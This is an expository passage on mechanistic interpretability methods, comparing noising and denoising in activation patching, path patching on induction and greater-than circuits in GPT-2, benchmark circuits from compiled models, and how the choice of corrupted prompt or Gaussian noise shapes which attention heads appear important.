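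Transformers are not linear. For example, an attention score is a product of a query and a key. Suppose the output is q × k, where q and k both equal 1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 + d on the clean one. The noising effect of q is (1 + d)² − (1 + d) = d + d², and the denoising effect is d. The difference between them, d², is the interaction. With d = 1, the effects are 2 and 1. With d = 0.1, they are 0.11 and 0.10. As the prompts become more similar, the interaction shrinks faster than the effects, so the two directions give increasingly similar results.

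Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction for six heads in the IOI circuit. They moved each head's replacement activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula predicts this roughly straight line if the curvature stays about the same, because only m varied in the test.

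They then compared whole rankings. For each task they calculated every attention head's average noising and denoising effects, and the rank correlation between the two. GPT-2 small gave these values:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one gendered word | 0.603 |
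| Greater-than | last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. This would explain why Vig and colleagues, whose prompts differed by one pronoun, found the two effects about equal and assumed there was no interaction. But the number of changed words is a poor guide, since the greater-than prompts differ by only two digits. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how nonlinear the later layers are.

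A low correlation across all heads can also make the two rankings seem to disagree more than they do, because the order of the many heads with negligible effects is mostly noise, as in Jantsch and colleagues' comparison. To see whether the disagreement matters, we have to look at the heads with large effects.

A similar disagreement appears in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that ablating a single attention head did the most damage in one layer, while patching a single head restored the most in another. The study used only two datasets.

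### Two rankings of the IOI heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names. These are the results for ten of the heads, ranked from the most positive effect to the most negative:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
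|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
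| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 8.6 has the largest effect under noising but ranks 133rd by denoising. Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising, but its effect under noising is only about a ninth as large.

The known structure of the circuit suggests why head 9.9 scores so differently. Patching its corrupted activation into the clean run removes little of the logit difference, because the other name movers still write "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less than before. In the corrupted run, no other head is copying "Mary", so restoring the clean output of 9.9 has a large effect. Head 10.7 also probably does little to suppress "Mary" there, because a prompt with three other names usually contains no "Mary" for it to attend to.

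The early heads show the opposite pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has none. Restoring one head's signal in that run might redirect the name movers' attention. But the name movers could then copy only one of the three names in the corrupted prompt, while the logit difference compares "Mary" with "John". The early heads behave like inputs to an AND gate, since their signal matters only if the rest of the circuit is working and the right names are there to copy.

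Suppose a researcher kept the 26 top-ranked heads, the same number as in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Ranking by noising would include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, at ranks between 2 and 26. Ranking by denoising would include only one of them, induction head 5.5, so the researcher would find the heads that write the name but miss almost all the early heads that determine which name is written. This difference depends on the corrupted prompt. When the names are swapped, noising also leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

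Noising underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by denoising, but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by noising. Only the last, head 9.0, would fall outside the top 26 by noising.

Name mover 9.6 falls much further in the ranking. Corrupting it *raises* the logit difference by 0.473, presumably because later heads more than compensate, so it ranks third from the bottom. It ranks this low partly because the heads are sorted by signed effect. If they were sorted by size alone, 9.6 would rank ninth, and a researcher would keep it but might mistake it for a head that works against the answer.

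These averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs of prompts, but the effect varies widely from pair to pair. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average effect, so a ranking from a handful of prompts could be quite different.

### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then patch the chosen ones together. This brings in a second kind of interaction, between the patched components:

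cross-interaction of A and B = noising effect of A and B together − noising effect of A − noising effect of B

The cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate, the reverse of the signs for the single-component interaction. It is the change in A's noising effect once B is corrupted. Corrupting B removes A's effect at an AND gate and creates one at an OR gate.

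With more than two components, every pair, triple and larger group can add its own term to the total effect. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million such groups. The 26 individual scores contain none of these terms, so they can't predict the effect of patching all the heads at once. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and backups together, the combined effect was nearly twice the sum of the single effects. For a random set of the same number of heads, the single effects added up almost exactly to the combined effect.

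Cross-interactions also explain why noising more heads can reduce the logit difference less. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the 26 circuit heads of GPT-2 small at every position, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads. Noising all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual sentences.

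To explain this, they treated the circuit and the other 118 heads as two components:

| Heads noised | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
| Cross-interaction | −2.52 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

(The small discrepancy comes from rounding.) While the circuit is intact, the other heads help, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

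The result is less strange given the logit difference that remains after patching. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task was 3.56 before patching. If it was similar here, a fall of 3.68 would leave the model with almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", as we should expect when every head has activations from a prompt with neither name. A fall of 4.75 would leave it preferring "John". In that case, the circuit heads are responding to one prompt and the remaining heads to another, and this mixture moves the output further from the right answer than corrupting every head does.

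Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already observed a version of this with edges instead of heads. They tested whether removing a published circuit does more damage than removing a random one. When they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit, for both the IOI and greater-than circuits. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, and suspected that artefacts of the prompts caused the result. The cross-interaction gives a more specific explanation, at least for the IOI heads.

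Faithfulness scores have the same problem. To calculate one, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output changes. For this circuit, the change is 1.44, which combines the effects of 118 heads and the interactions among them. Heads with opposing effects can cancel out, so a score near zero doesn't show that the heads outside the circuit are inactive.

### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

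To check a circuit-finding method, researchers need models whose true circuit they know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that builds such models by turning human-readable programs directly into transformer weights. Researchers have used these compiled models to evaluate automatic methods, including ACDC.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated the interaction in 129 compiled programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs they tested. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

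This happens because the compiler gives each variable in the program its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add, and the component behaves like an input to an ADDER gate.

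When the interaction is zero, noising and denoising give identical scores. A method that misses half of every OR gate can therefore score well on most of these programs. A good result shows that the method finds components whose effects are additive, but it is little evidence that the method finds backup heads or heads that matter only in combination.

The known circuits in compiled models also meet the criteria for a circuit unusually well. Shi and colleagues devised strict tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates all information relevant to the task, and whether every edge in it is necessary. Both compiled circuits they examined passed all three tests, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

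In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the benchmark more realistic. Because most weights in a compiled model are zero and none of its features share dimensions, they trained ordinary small transformers to carry out the same programs. During training, they swapped a component's activation between two inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two results. They also swapped components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output.

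This makes the weights look much more natural, but it probably doesn't add many interactions. Training uses the same swaps as noising and denoising. If a trained model gives the same outputs as the program in all four runs, it must have the same interaction. For tasks with a choice of answers, training fixes the answer but not the exact logits, so the match is only approximate and some interaction could remain.

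Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC clearly outperformed an earlier method, subnetwork probing, and a simple gradient-based method did poorly. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case check, meaning that a method that fails on such small, simple models won't give faithful circuits in large ones. That use is reasonable, but the ranking of the methods that pass is less likely to carry over to models with strong interactions, where ACDC's results can depend on the search order.

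*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends this benchmark, starting with 30 more programs and using the same training procedure. Only eight were usable, because 21 produced transformers that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs and one didn't compile in time. If transformers learn simple programs more easily, this filter may favour programs with few interactions.

### Using the interaction as evidence

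Vaidvanathan and colleagues advise against removing the interaction, even though it makes scores depend on context, and propose reporting it as a result in its own right. Ranking by the denoising effect removes the interaction, but it also removes almost all the early IOI heads.

They take this view from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argued that analysts often treat this term as a nuisance although it can be clinically informative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people but protect older people against it, two effects that a single average would hide.

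For the IOI heads, the interaction is negative for all three name movers and the four backups most like them, and positive for the S-inhibition heads and all the heads that feed them. A researcher who knew nothing about the circuit could use these signs to separate heads that others can partly replace from heads that depend on others. Measuring the interaction requires patching in both directions, which roughly doubles the number of runs.

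However, the sign alone doesn't identify the relationship. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with the S-inhibition heads, but relate to them in opposite ways. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head that feeds it have negative cross-interactions, as in an AND gate. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive ones, but they don't fit an OR gate because the negative name movers lower the logit difference. Corrupting head 8.6 halves their negative effect, from −1.25 to −0.62 for head 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for head 11.10.

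The interaction also poorly predicts which backups respond when the name movers are removed. Head 10.10 has a strong interaction of −0.368, but its effect hardly changes after the removal, while head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.074 and its effect grows sixfold. The dormant backup in the toy model shows how this can happen. Its activation is zero on both prompts, so m is zero and the interaction must be too, however large the backup's effect would be after the primary failed.

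Finding such a head requires measuring its cross-interaction with the right partners. To narrow the search, Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest grouping heads by function before testing the groups against each other. In GPT-2 small, they could use the groups that Wang and colleagues had already found by removing heads together. They caution that if a model spreads a function across many components, the interactions will mix several mechanisms and be hard to interpret.

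## Path patching tested on induction and greater-than

Noising and denoising change a component's output everywhere it is used. Path patching can change it in only one of those places, so it can show which components depend on which. In 2023, one study used path patching to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model, and another used it to trace how GPT-2 small chooses a later year in sentences about wars and treaties. Both studies separated paths that ordinary patching would have merged, but their results depended heavily on which paths the researchers chose to test.

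### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network as a tree so that every route has its own copy of the prompt. They duplicate an earlier component, and everything that feeds it, wherever two later components use its output, and they continue until each output feeds only one component. The rewritten network gives the same output as the original as long as all the copies of the prompt are identical.

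The paths that a hypothesis lists as important keep the original prompt, and all other paths receive the same second prompt, x′. Suppose three components each compute the same function f, and a later component averages their outputs. If all three receive x′, the average is f(x′), a normal value for that later component to receive. If each received a different prompt, the average would mix three unrelated values, which could push later layers off-distribution.

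### What the textbook account of induction leaves out

The induction study used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Given "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad". According to Elhage and colleagues (2021), a previous-token head in the first layer marks "bad" as the word after "so", and an induction head in the second layer finds that mark and copies "bad".

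Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. They then wrote this account out as paths. The induction heads' value input should need only the token being copied, and their query input only the current token, both read directly from the embeddings. Their key input should need only the output of head 0.0. This makes 15 paths in the song lyric they used as an example.

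They measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A hypothesis scores zero if it does no better than replacing all the input to the two induction heads with input from another text, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. Paths that bypass the induction heads always used the original text, so they could not inflate the score.

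The 15 paths explained 28.2 per cent. Restricting only the value input gave 64.1 per cent, only the query 48.7 per cent and only the key 53.3 per cent, so all three parts of the account were incomplete. Three rounds of additions followed:

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained | What the added paths carry |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% | |
| With positional paths | 48.6% | copies of a token passed on by first-layer heads |
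| With longer matches | 55.2% | information about several recent tokens |
| With extra key paths for head 1.5 | 73.5% | the identity of a token that may be worth repeating |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads had evidently learned to use these copies as well as the embedding, though the earlier assumption was that they used only the embedding. Adding the positional paths raised the score for the value input to 86.2 per cent and for the query to 72.6 per cent.

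The result for the key input barely improved, to 55.8 per cent, which suggested that the input used tokens further back than the previous one. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, especially 0.6, spread their attention over several recent tokens, so the model can match a phrase instead of a single word. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a window of three tokens was enough.

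To find the rest, they looked at which tokens the restricted model predicted worse. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about a musician. They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means attending to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them, and copying those too. The third hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and more than half on tokens that repeat an earlier, uncommon one. Adding direct routes from the copied token to head 1.5's key brought the total explained to 73.5 per cent.

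A higher score is only modest evidence for the explanation behind each added path, because every added path returns some of the original information to the induction heads. The evidence for parroting is stronger because the errors occurred on the predicted kind of token and the head's attention patterns are consistent with parroting. More than a quarter of the effect is still unexplained, even though the model has only two layers.

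### Direct and indirect effects in the greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) applied path patching to a larger model, GPT-2 small. After a start year of 1732, the model should complete "17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien subtracted the total probability of the other years from that of the later years, and the difference averaged 81.7 per cent. Their corrupted prompts changed the start year's last two digits to 01, so a component that received one would favour nearly every year.

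They worked backwards from the output. They first patched each component's direct path to the logits, which identified MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP cannot move information about the start year from earlier in the sentence, so they looked for the components that supplied it. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 10 affects the output both directly and through MLP 11. To test a component C that feeds MLP 10, they therefore patched two paths together: C → MLP 10 → output and C → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → output. Continuing this way, they traced the computation back to MLP 8 and to six heads in layers 5 to 8 that attend to the start year.

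Patching an MLP's direct path and its paths through later MLPs separately gave these drops in performance:

| Component | Direct path to the output | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

For MLP 10, the second figure is its effect through MLP 11. Ordinary patching would give each MLP one score, so MLP 8 and MLP 10 would both look important. The path scores show that MLP 10 mostly contributes to the answer directly, while MLP 8 mostly acts through the other MLPs. Projecting the MLPs' outputs onto the year tokens supports this, since MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year and MLP 8 does not.

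Hanna and colleagues then gave the original prompt only to the paths in their circuit and the corrupted prompt to all the others. The model kept nearly nine tenths of its performance, with a probability difference of 72.7 per cent. When they swapped the prompts, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent.

### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda use the term "mediation" when a component affects the output only through later components, as MLP 8 mostly does. They use "amplification" or "calibration" when the component also writes to the output directly, which is closer to what MLP 10 does.

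Suppose A's activation differs between the two prompts, and restoring or corrupting it changes the output by 3. Under amplification, A adds 2 directly and causes B to add 1. Under mediation, A adds nothing directly, but its signal causes B to add 1 and another component, D, to add 2.

| Measurement | Amplification | Mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only A's direct path to the output | 2 | 0 |

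Patching A and B gives the same two scores in both cases. If B were the only mediator, its score would equal A's and reveal the structure, but a real model usually has several mediators. Path patching distinguishes the cases with one more measurement. The distinction matters for editing the model. Removing B cuts off a third of A's effect in either case, but removing all the later components that read A's output could eliminate the effect only if it is mediated.

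### Too many paths to list

At a single position in GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through any one of 12 heads in each attention layer or skip the layer, which makes 13 options. At each MLP block it has two. The number of paths is therefore

13¹² × 2¹² ≈ 10¹⁷

Testing all the paths at a thousand per second would take about three million years, and the path count does not include movement between positions or the separate query, key and value inputs.

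Testing single connections takes much less compute. *Beyond Patching* (2026) estimates that GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges between components and that testing each one takes one run of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an edge's score as the change in the output measure when only the signal along that edge is replaced. But this score combines the effects of all the routes that continue from the edge. If one route adds 1 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, the edge's score is zero even though both routes are active.

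Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test the unlisted paths by corrupting them all at once. A failed test shows that the hypothesis is missing something. A passed test shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the model may still use the others. They give the example of a majority vote among identical components. If five components vote and the hypothesis lists three of them, the other two can never change the result, so the hypothesis scores perfectly even though it omits them. Several correlated heuristics feeding a function that saturates would behave almost the same way.

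The direction of patching also changes how many paths seem necessary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", a head carries "Nobel" to a neuron that also receives "Peace". In the corrupted run, it is enough to restore the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes on the restored signal. When corrupting the clean run, the experimenter must leave three paths uncorrupted, including the one from the head to the neuron.

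When Hanna and colleagues extended their greater-than circuit back to the input, they traced what fed the attention heads' values but not what fed their queries. Corrupting the heads' queries and keys together reduced performance by 15 per cent, so these inputs matter somewhat. The final test left all the queries intact, so its result, a probability difference of 71.5 per cent, cannot show whether they had found the components that supply the queries.

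Path patching tests whether one component feeds another, so it can miss components that substitute for each other without being connected. Hanna and colleagues found that each of the first four MLPs relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later ablated these MLPs in pairs. Removing MLP 1 lowered the average logit advantage of the later years by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. If the MLPs only formed a chain, removing two should lower the advantage by less than the sum, because removing the first already takes away part of the second's input. MLPs 1 and 2 therefore seem to do overlapping work for later components.

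### What a backward search never reaches

Nobody can list every path, so most studies search backwards from the logits, as Hanna and colleagues did. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also starts with the heads that have the largest direct effects on the logits, then looks for the heads that affect those. ACDC automates the procedure for edges, exploring further upstream only from edges whose effect reaches a threshold.

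A component with no visible effect therefore never becomes a receiver. In the earlier toy model, the backup C writes nothing while the primary component A is active, so the first step of the search drops C and the search never tests the path from A to C that would reveal the backup. If another component U supplied C's input, patching the path U → C → output would also show zero effect, because C stays inactive while A is active. Finding dormant routes therefore requires an ablation as well as a longer list of paths.

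The threshold can also remove active routes. If ten heads each carry a tenth of the signal to a receiver and the cutoff is 15 per cent, the search drops all ten and everything upstream of them. *APP* (2025), which speeds up path patching by first pruning heads, makes the cutoff stricter for senders further from the receiver. This should reduce spurious connections, but it also makes the search more likely to drop early heads whose output goes straight to late ones, because the residual stream lets a head in layer 8 read from layer 0 as directly as from layer 7.

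In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) applied a filter even earlier when studying how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as months and numbers. They removed components one at a time, kept only those whose removal pushed performance below 80 per cent, and then tested paths among those that remained. This filter can discard a component that has a good substitute before any path is tested. They report that several slightly different circuits performed about equally well on the same task, as one would expect if components can replace each other. The most important heads appeared in most of these circuits, so the uncertainty mainly concerns the weaker ones.

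### Frozen components and mixed inputs

Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but let MLP blocks recompute, so each of their paths from one head to another includes every route through or around the MLP blocks in between. A head in layer 7 and a receiver in layer 9 have two MLP blocks between them, which makes four routes. A layer 0 head has twelve MLP blocks between it and the logits, which makes 4,096. Hanna and colleagues treated MLPs as separate components, so their direct paths exclude routes through MLPs and their scores are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'.

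Freezing also prevents the compensation that a real change would cause. A name mover's direct path effect therefore poorly predicts what happens when the head is removed, although it is a good measure of what the head writes.

One way to check a route is to test whether it is enough to produce an effect and whether the effect survives without it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) applies both tests to the hypothesis that changes in earlier attention layers alter a model's answer by changing where a set of later "decision heads" attend. For the first test, the researchers patched the earlier layers, recorded the decision heads' resulting attention patterns, and copied only those patterns into an untouched run. For the second, they patched the earlier layers but froze the decision heads' patterns. Both tests indicated that the decision heads' attention carries a substantial part of the effect.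 If copying the patterns had reproduced most of the effect but freezing them had removed little, another route could probably have replaced this one.

Both versions produce mixed inputs. In Hanna and colleagues' test of the whole circuit, MLP 9 received the start year 32 from the heads in the circuit and the year 01 from components outside it, but no sentence in the task has two start years. Using the same corrupted prompt for all the unlisted paths doesn't prevent this, because the conflict is between listed and unlisted paths that meet at the same component.

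The circuit's high score is more impressive given this conflict, but a low score would have been ambiguous. It could have meant that the circuit lacked an important path, or that the mixture disrupted components that otherwise work. The patched model also did not match the intact model exactly. The intact model gives the year just after the start year 6.0 percentage points more probability than the year just before it. This gap was 8 points in the patched model and 10.5 in the version extended back to the input. The omitted components may normally narrow the gap, or the mixed input may widen it.

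### Effects that cancel

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute change in loss because signed changes can cancel. If restricting the model raised the loss by 1 on half the tokens and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the average loss would not change, but the average absolute change would be 1. In their example, an article about a musician mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The restricted model is worse at induction, so it does better on "Jazz", although it does worse on other repeated names. Errors can also cancel in Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, because it compares average logit differences.

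Paths can also cancel within a single prompt. If one path carries x and another carries approximately −x, patching either one changes the output, but patching both changes almost nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that the pair will then count as unimportant under the test. A researcher could therefore dismiss head L0H2 in GELU-4L together with the heads that erase its output. That would fairly describe their combined effect on the tested text, but it could be wrong for text where the erasure is incomplete.

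*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) shows how badly averages can distort the scores. It examines a small transformer that distinguishes sprays of particles produced by top quarks from background. Rai and Ganguly call their method path patching, but they insert a head's clean output into the corrupted run and recompute everything after it, so their "direct effect" is the total effect measured by denoising. They divide this effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted averages, so a score of 1 should mean full recovery.

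Those averages were 0.021 and 0.089, which makes the divisor −0.068. The clean average is probably so small because it combines both classes, whose averages near the end of the model are about +3.7 and −2.5. Dividing by such a small number gave scores from −2.95 to 4.25. One head, L1H3, looked harmful because it scored −2.48, but when Rai and Ganguly added it to a circuit of four other heads, the chance of ranking a top-quark jet above a background jet rose from 90.9 to 94.7 per cent. They conclude that the head works only together with earlier heads. The improvement supports this, and the scores kept their signs under a second kind of corruption, but we can learn very little from the size of the original score.

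### The recanting witness

Even with a complete list of paths and no averaging, a path may have no single effect to measure. The reason is the recanting witness, a condition that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described in 2005. Suppose a drug changes blood pressure, which affects the kidneys, and both blood pressure and the kidneys affect survival. To isolate the effect through the kidneys, the kidneys would have to respond to the treated blood pressure while the rest of the body responds to the untreated one. Blood pressure is the "witness" because it would need two contradictory values in the same patient, which no ordinary trial can arrange.

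In the greater-than circuit, the attention heads' output reaches MLP 9 both directly and through MLP 8. Isolating the route through MLP 8 requires giving MLP 8 the heads' output for the year 01 while MLP 9 still receives their output for 32 directly.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates this situation for every component, because whatever a component reads also continues past it to later layers. For an attention head, the other heads in its layer also carry information from the same source.

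The experiment that is impossible with patients is possible in a neural network, because we can copy a signal and send different versions to different components. We can therefore compute the effect of one path, but the result still depends on what the other path carries. Suppose a witness W is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a component M copies W, and the output is M × W. If the direct path from W holds its clean value, corrupting M lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the path through M has an effect of 1. If the direct path holds its corrupted value, the output is 0 whatever the value of M, so the path through M has an effect of 0.

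The two answers differ by the same interaction that separates noising from denoising. This interaction disappears if later layers simply add the two routes, so the recanting witness does not make every path score misleading. An experimenter can check whether it matters for a particular path by corrupting that path alone in the clean run, restoring it alone in the corrupted run, and comparing the two effects.

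## How the corrupted prompt decides which heads are visible

All of these experiments compare two runs of the model, so they can detect only components whose activations differ between the runs. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that represent that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, even though the answer "Germany" may depend on them.

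Other prompt pairs reveal other components. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Ending the sentence with "the city of" in one prompt and "the country of" in the other shows where the model determines which fact about the landmark to recall. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, argues that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, so it uses two corruptions, one that changes the symbol of the right option and one that changes its content.

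### Four ways to corrupt one sentence

In the IOI task, the clean prompt names Mary and John and then repeats John. Researchers have corrupted such sentences in at least four ways:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | who the repeated name refers to | a name repeats, and it is the second of the two |
| Mary, John … Mary | which name repeats, and so its position | the first two names |
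| Alice, Bob … John | the first two names, and no name repeats | the last name |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | all the names, and no name repeats | the rest of the sentence |

These differences help explain why induction head 5.5 ranked second when Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised with three unrelated names, but neither it nor the other three induction heads ranked in the top 26 when they swapped the names instead. They describe this corruption only as swapping the name tokens, but the result makes sense if the two names change places throughout, as in the first row. The induction heads then detect a repeated name at the same position in both runs, and only its identity differs. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit depends more than twice as much on the position of the repeated name as on its identity, so most of the induction heads' signal would be the same on both prompts.

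In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried the second and third corruptions. They denoised one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations from the average. Changing only the last name revealed induction head 5.5, three of the four S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers and one name mover, 9.9. Changing the first two names revealed all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads.

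Each corruption seems to trace different information. Changing the last name in the prompt changes which name is the answer, while changing the first two replaces the names to choose from. The direction of patching probably also affects which heads are visible. If the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", restoring an S-inhibition head's signal can't make the name movers copy that name.

### Causal tracing with noise

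A matched prompt takes some effort to write, because the replacement should make sense in the sentence and have the same number of tokens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used random noise instead. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and save its internal states.
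2. Run it again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the model's embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved state restored, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

This is denoising, but no text could produce the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

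Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers had a clear peak around layer 16, but with a swapped subject there was almost no peak. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

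Both results could be correct answers to different questions. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so MLP blocks that identify the subject as a landmark may do much the same thing in both runs. Noise also obscures the fact that the subject is a landmark, so restoring those blocks would then have a larger effect. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak is illusory, and noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks. When the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J did addition and subtraction, changing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reproduced the original calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

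### Evidence that noise disrupts the model

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise damages the mechanisms they were trying to locate, so they measured attention in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the corrupted prompt changed the last name, these heads showed the same attention pattern with the two names' roles reversed. When noise obscured the last name, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other.

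Name movers that receive no signal about which name is repeated should attend to both, so the split alone is weak evidence of damage. In a more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads' values, which should direct the name movers' attention. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 after a name change but only 0.49 after noise. The name movers' normal attention also returned almost completely after the name change, but not after noise. Noise had evidently disturbed something else that the name movers use.

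Noise also produced a misleading score for duplicate-token head 0.10, which normally helps the model. The head appeared to harm performance on two of the three output measures, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding before any other component can correct it.

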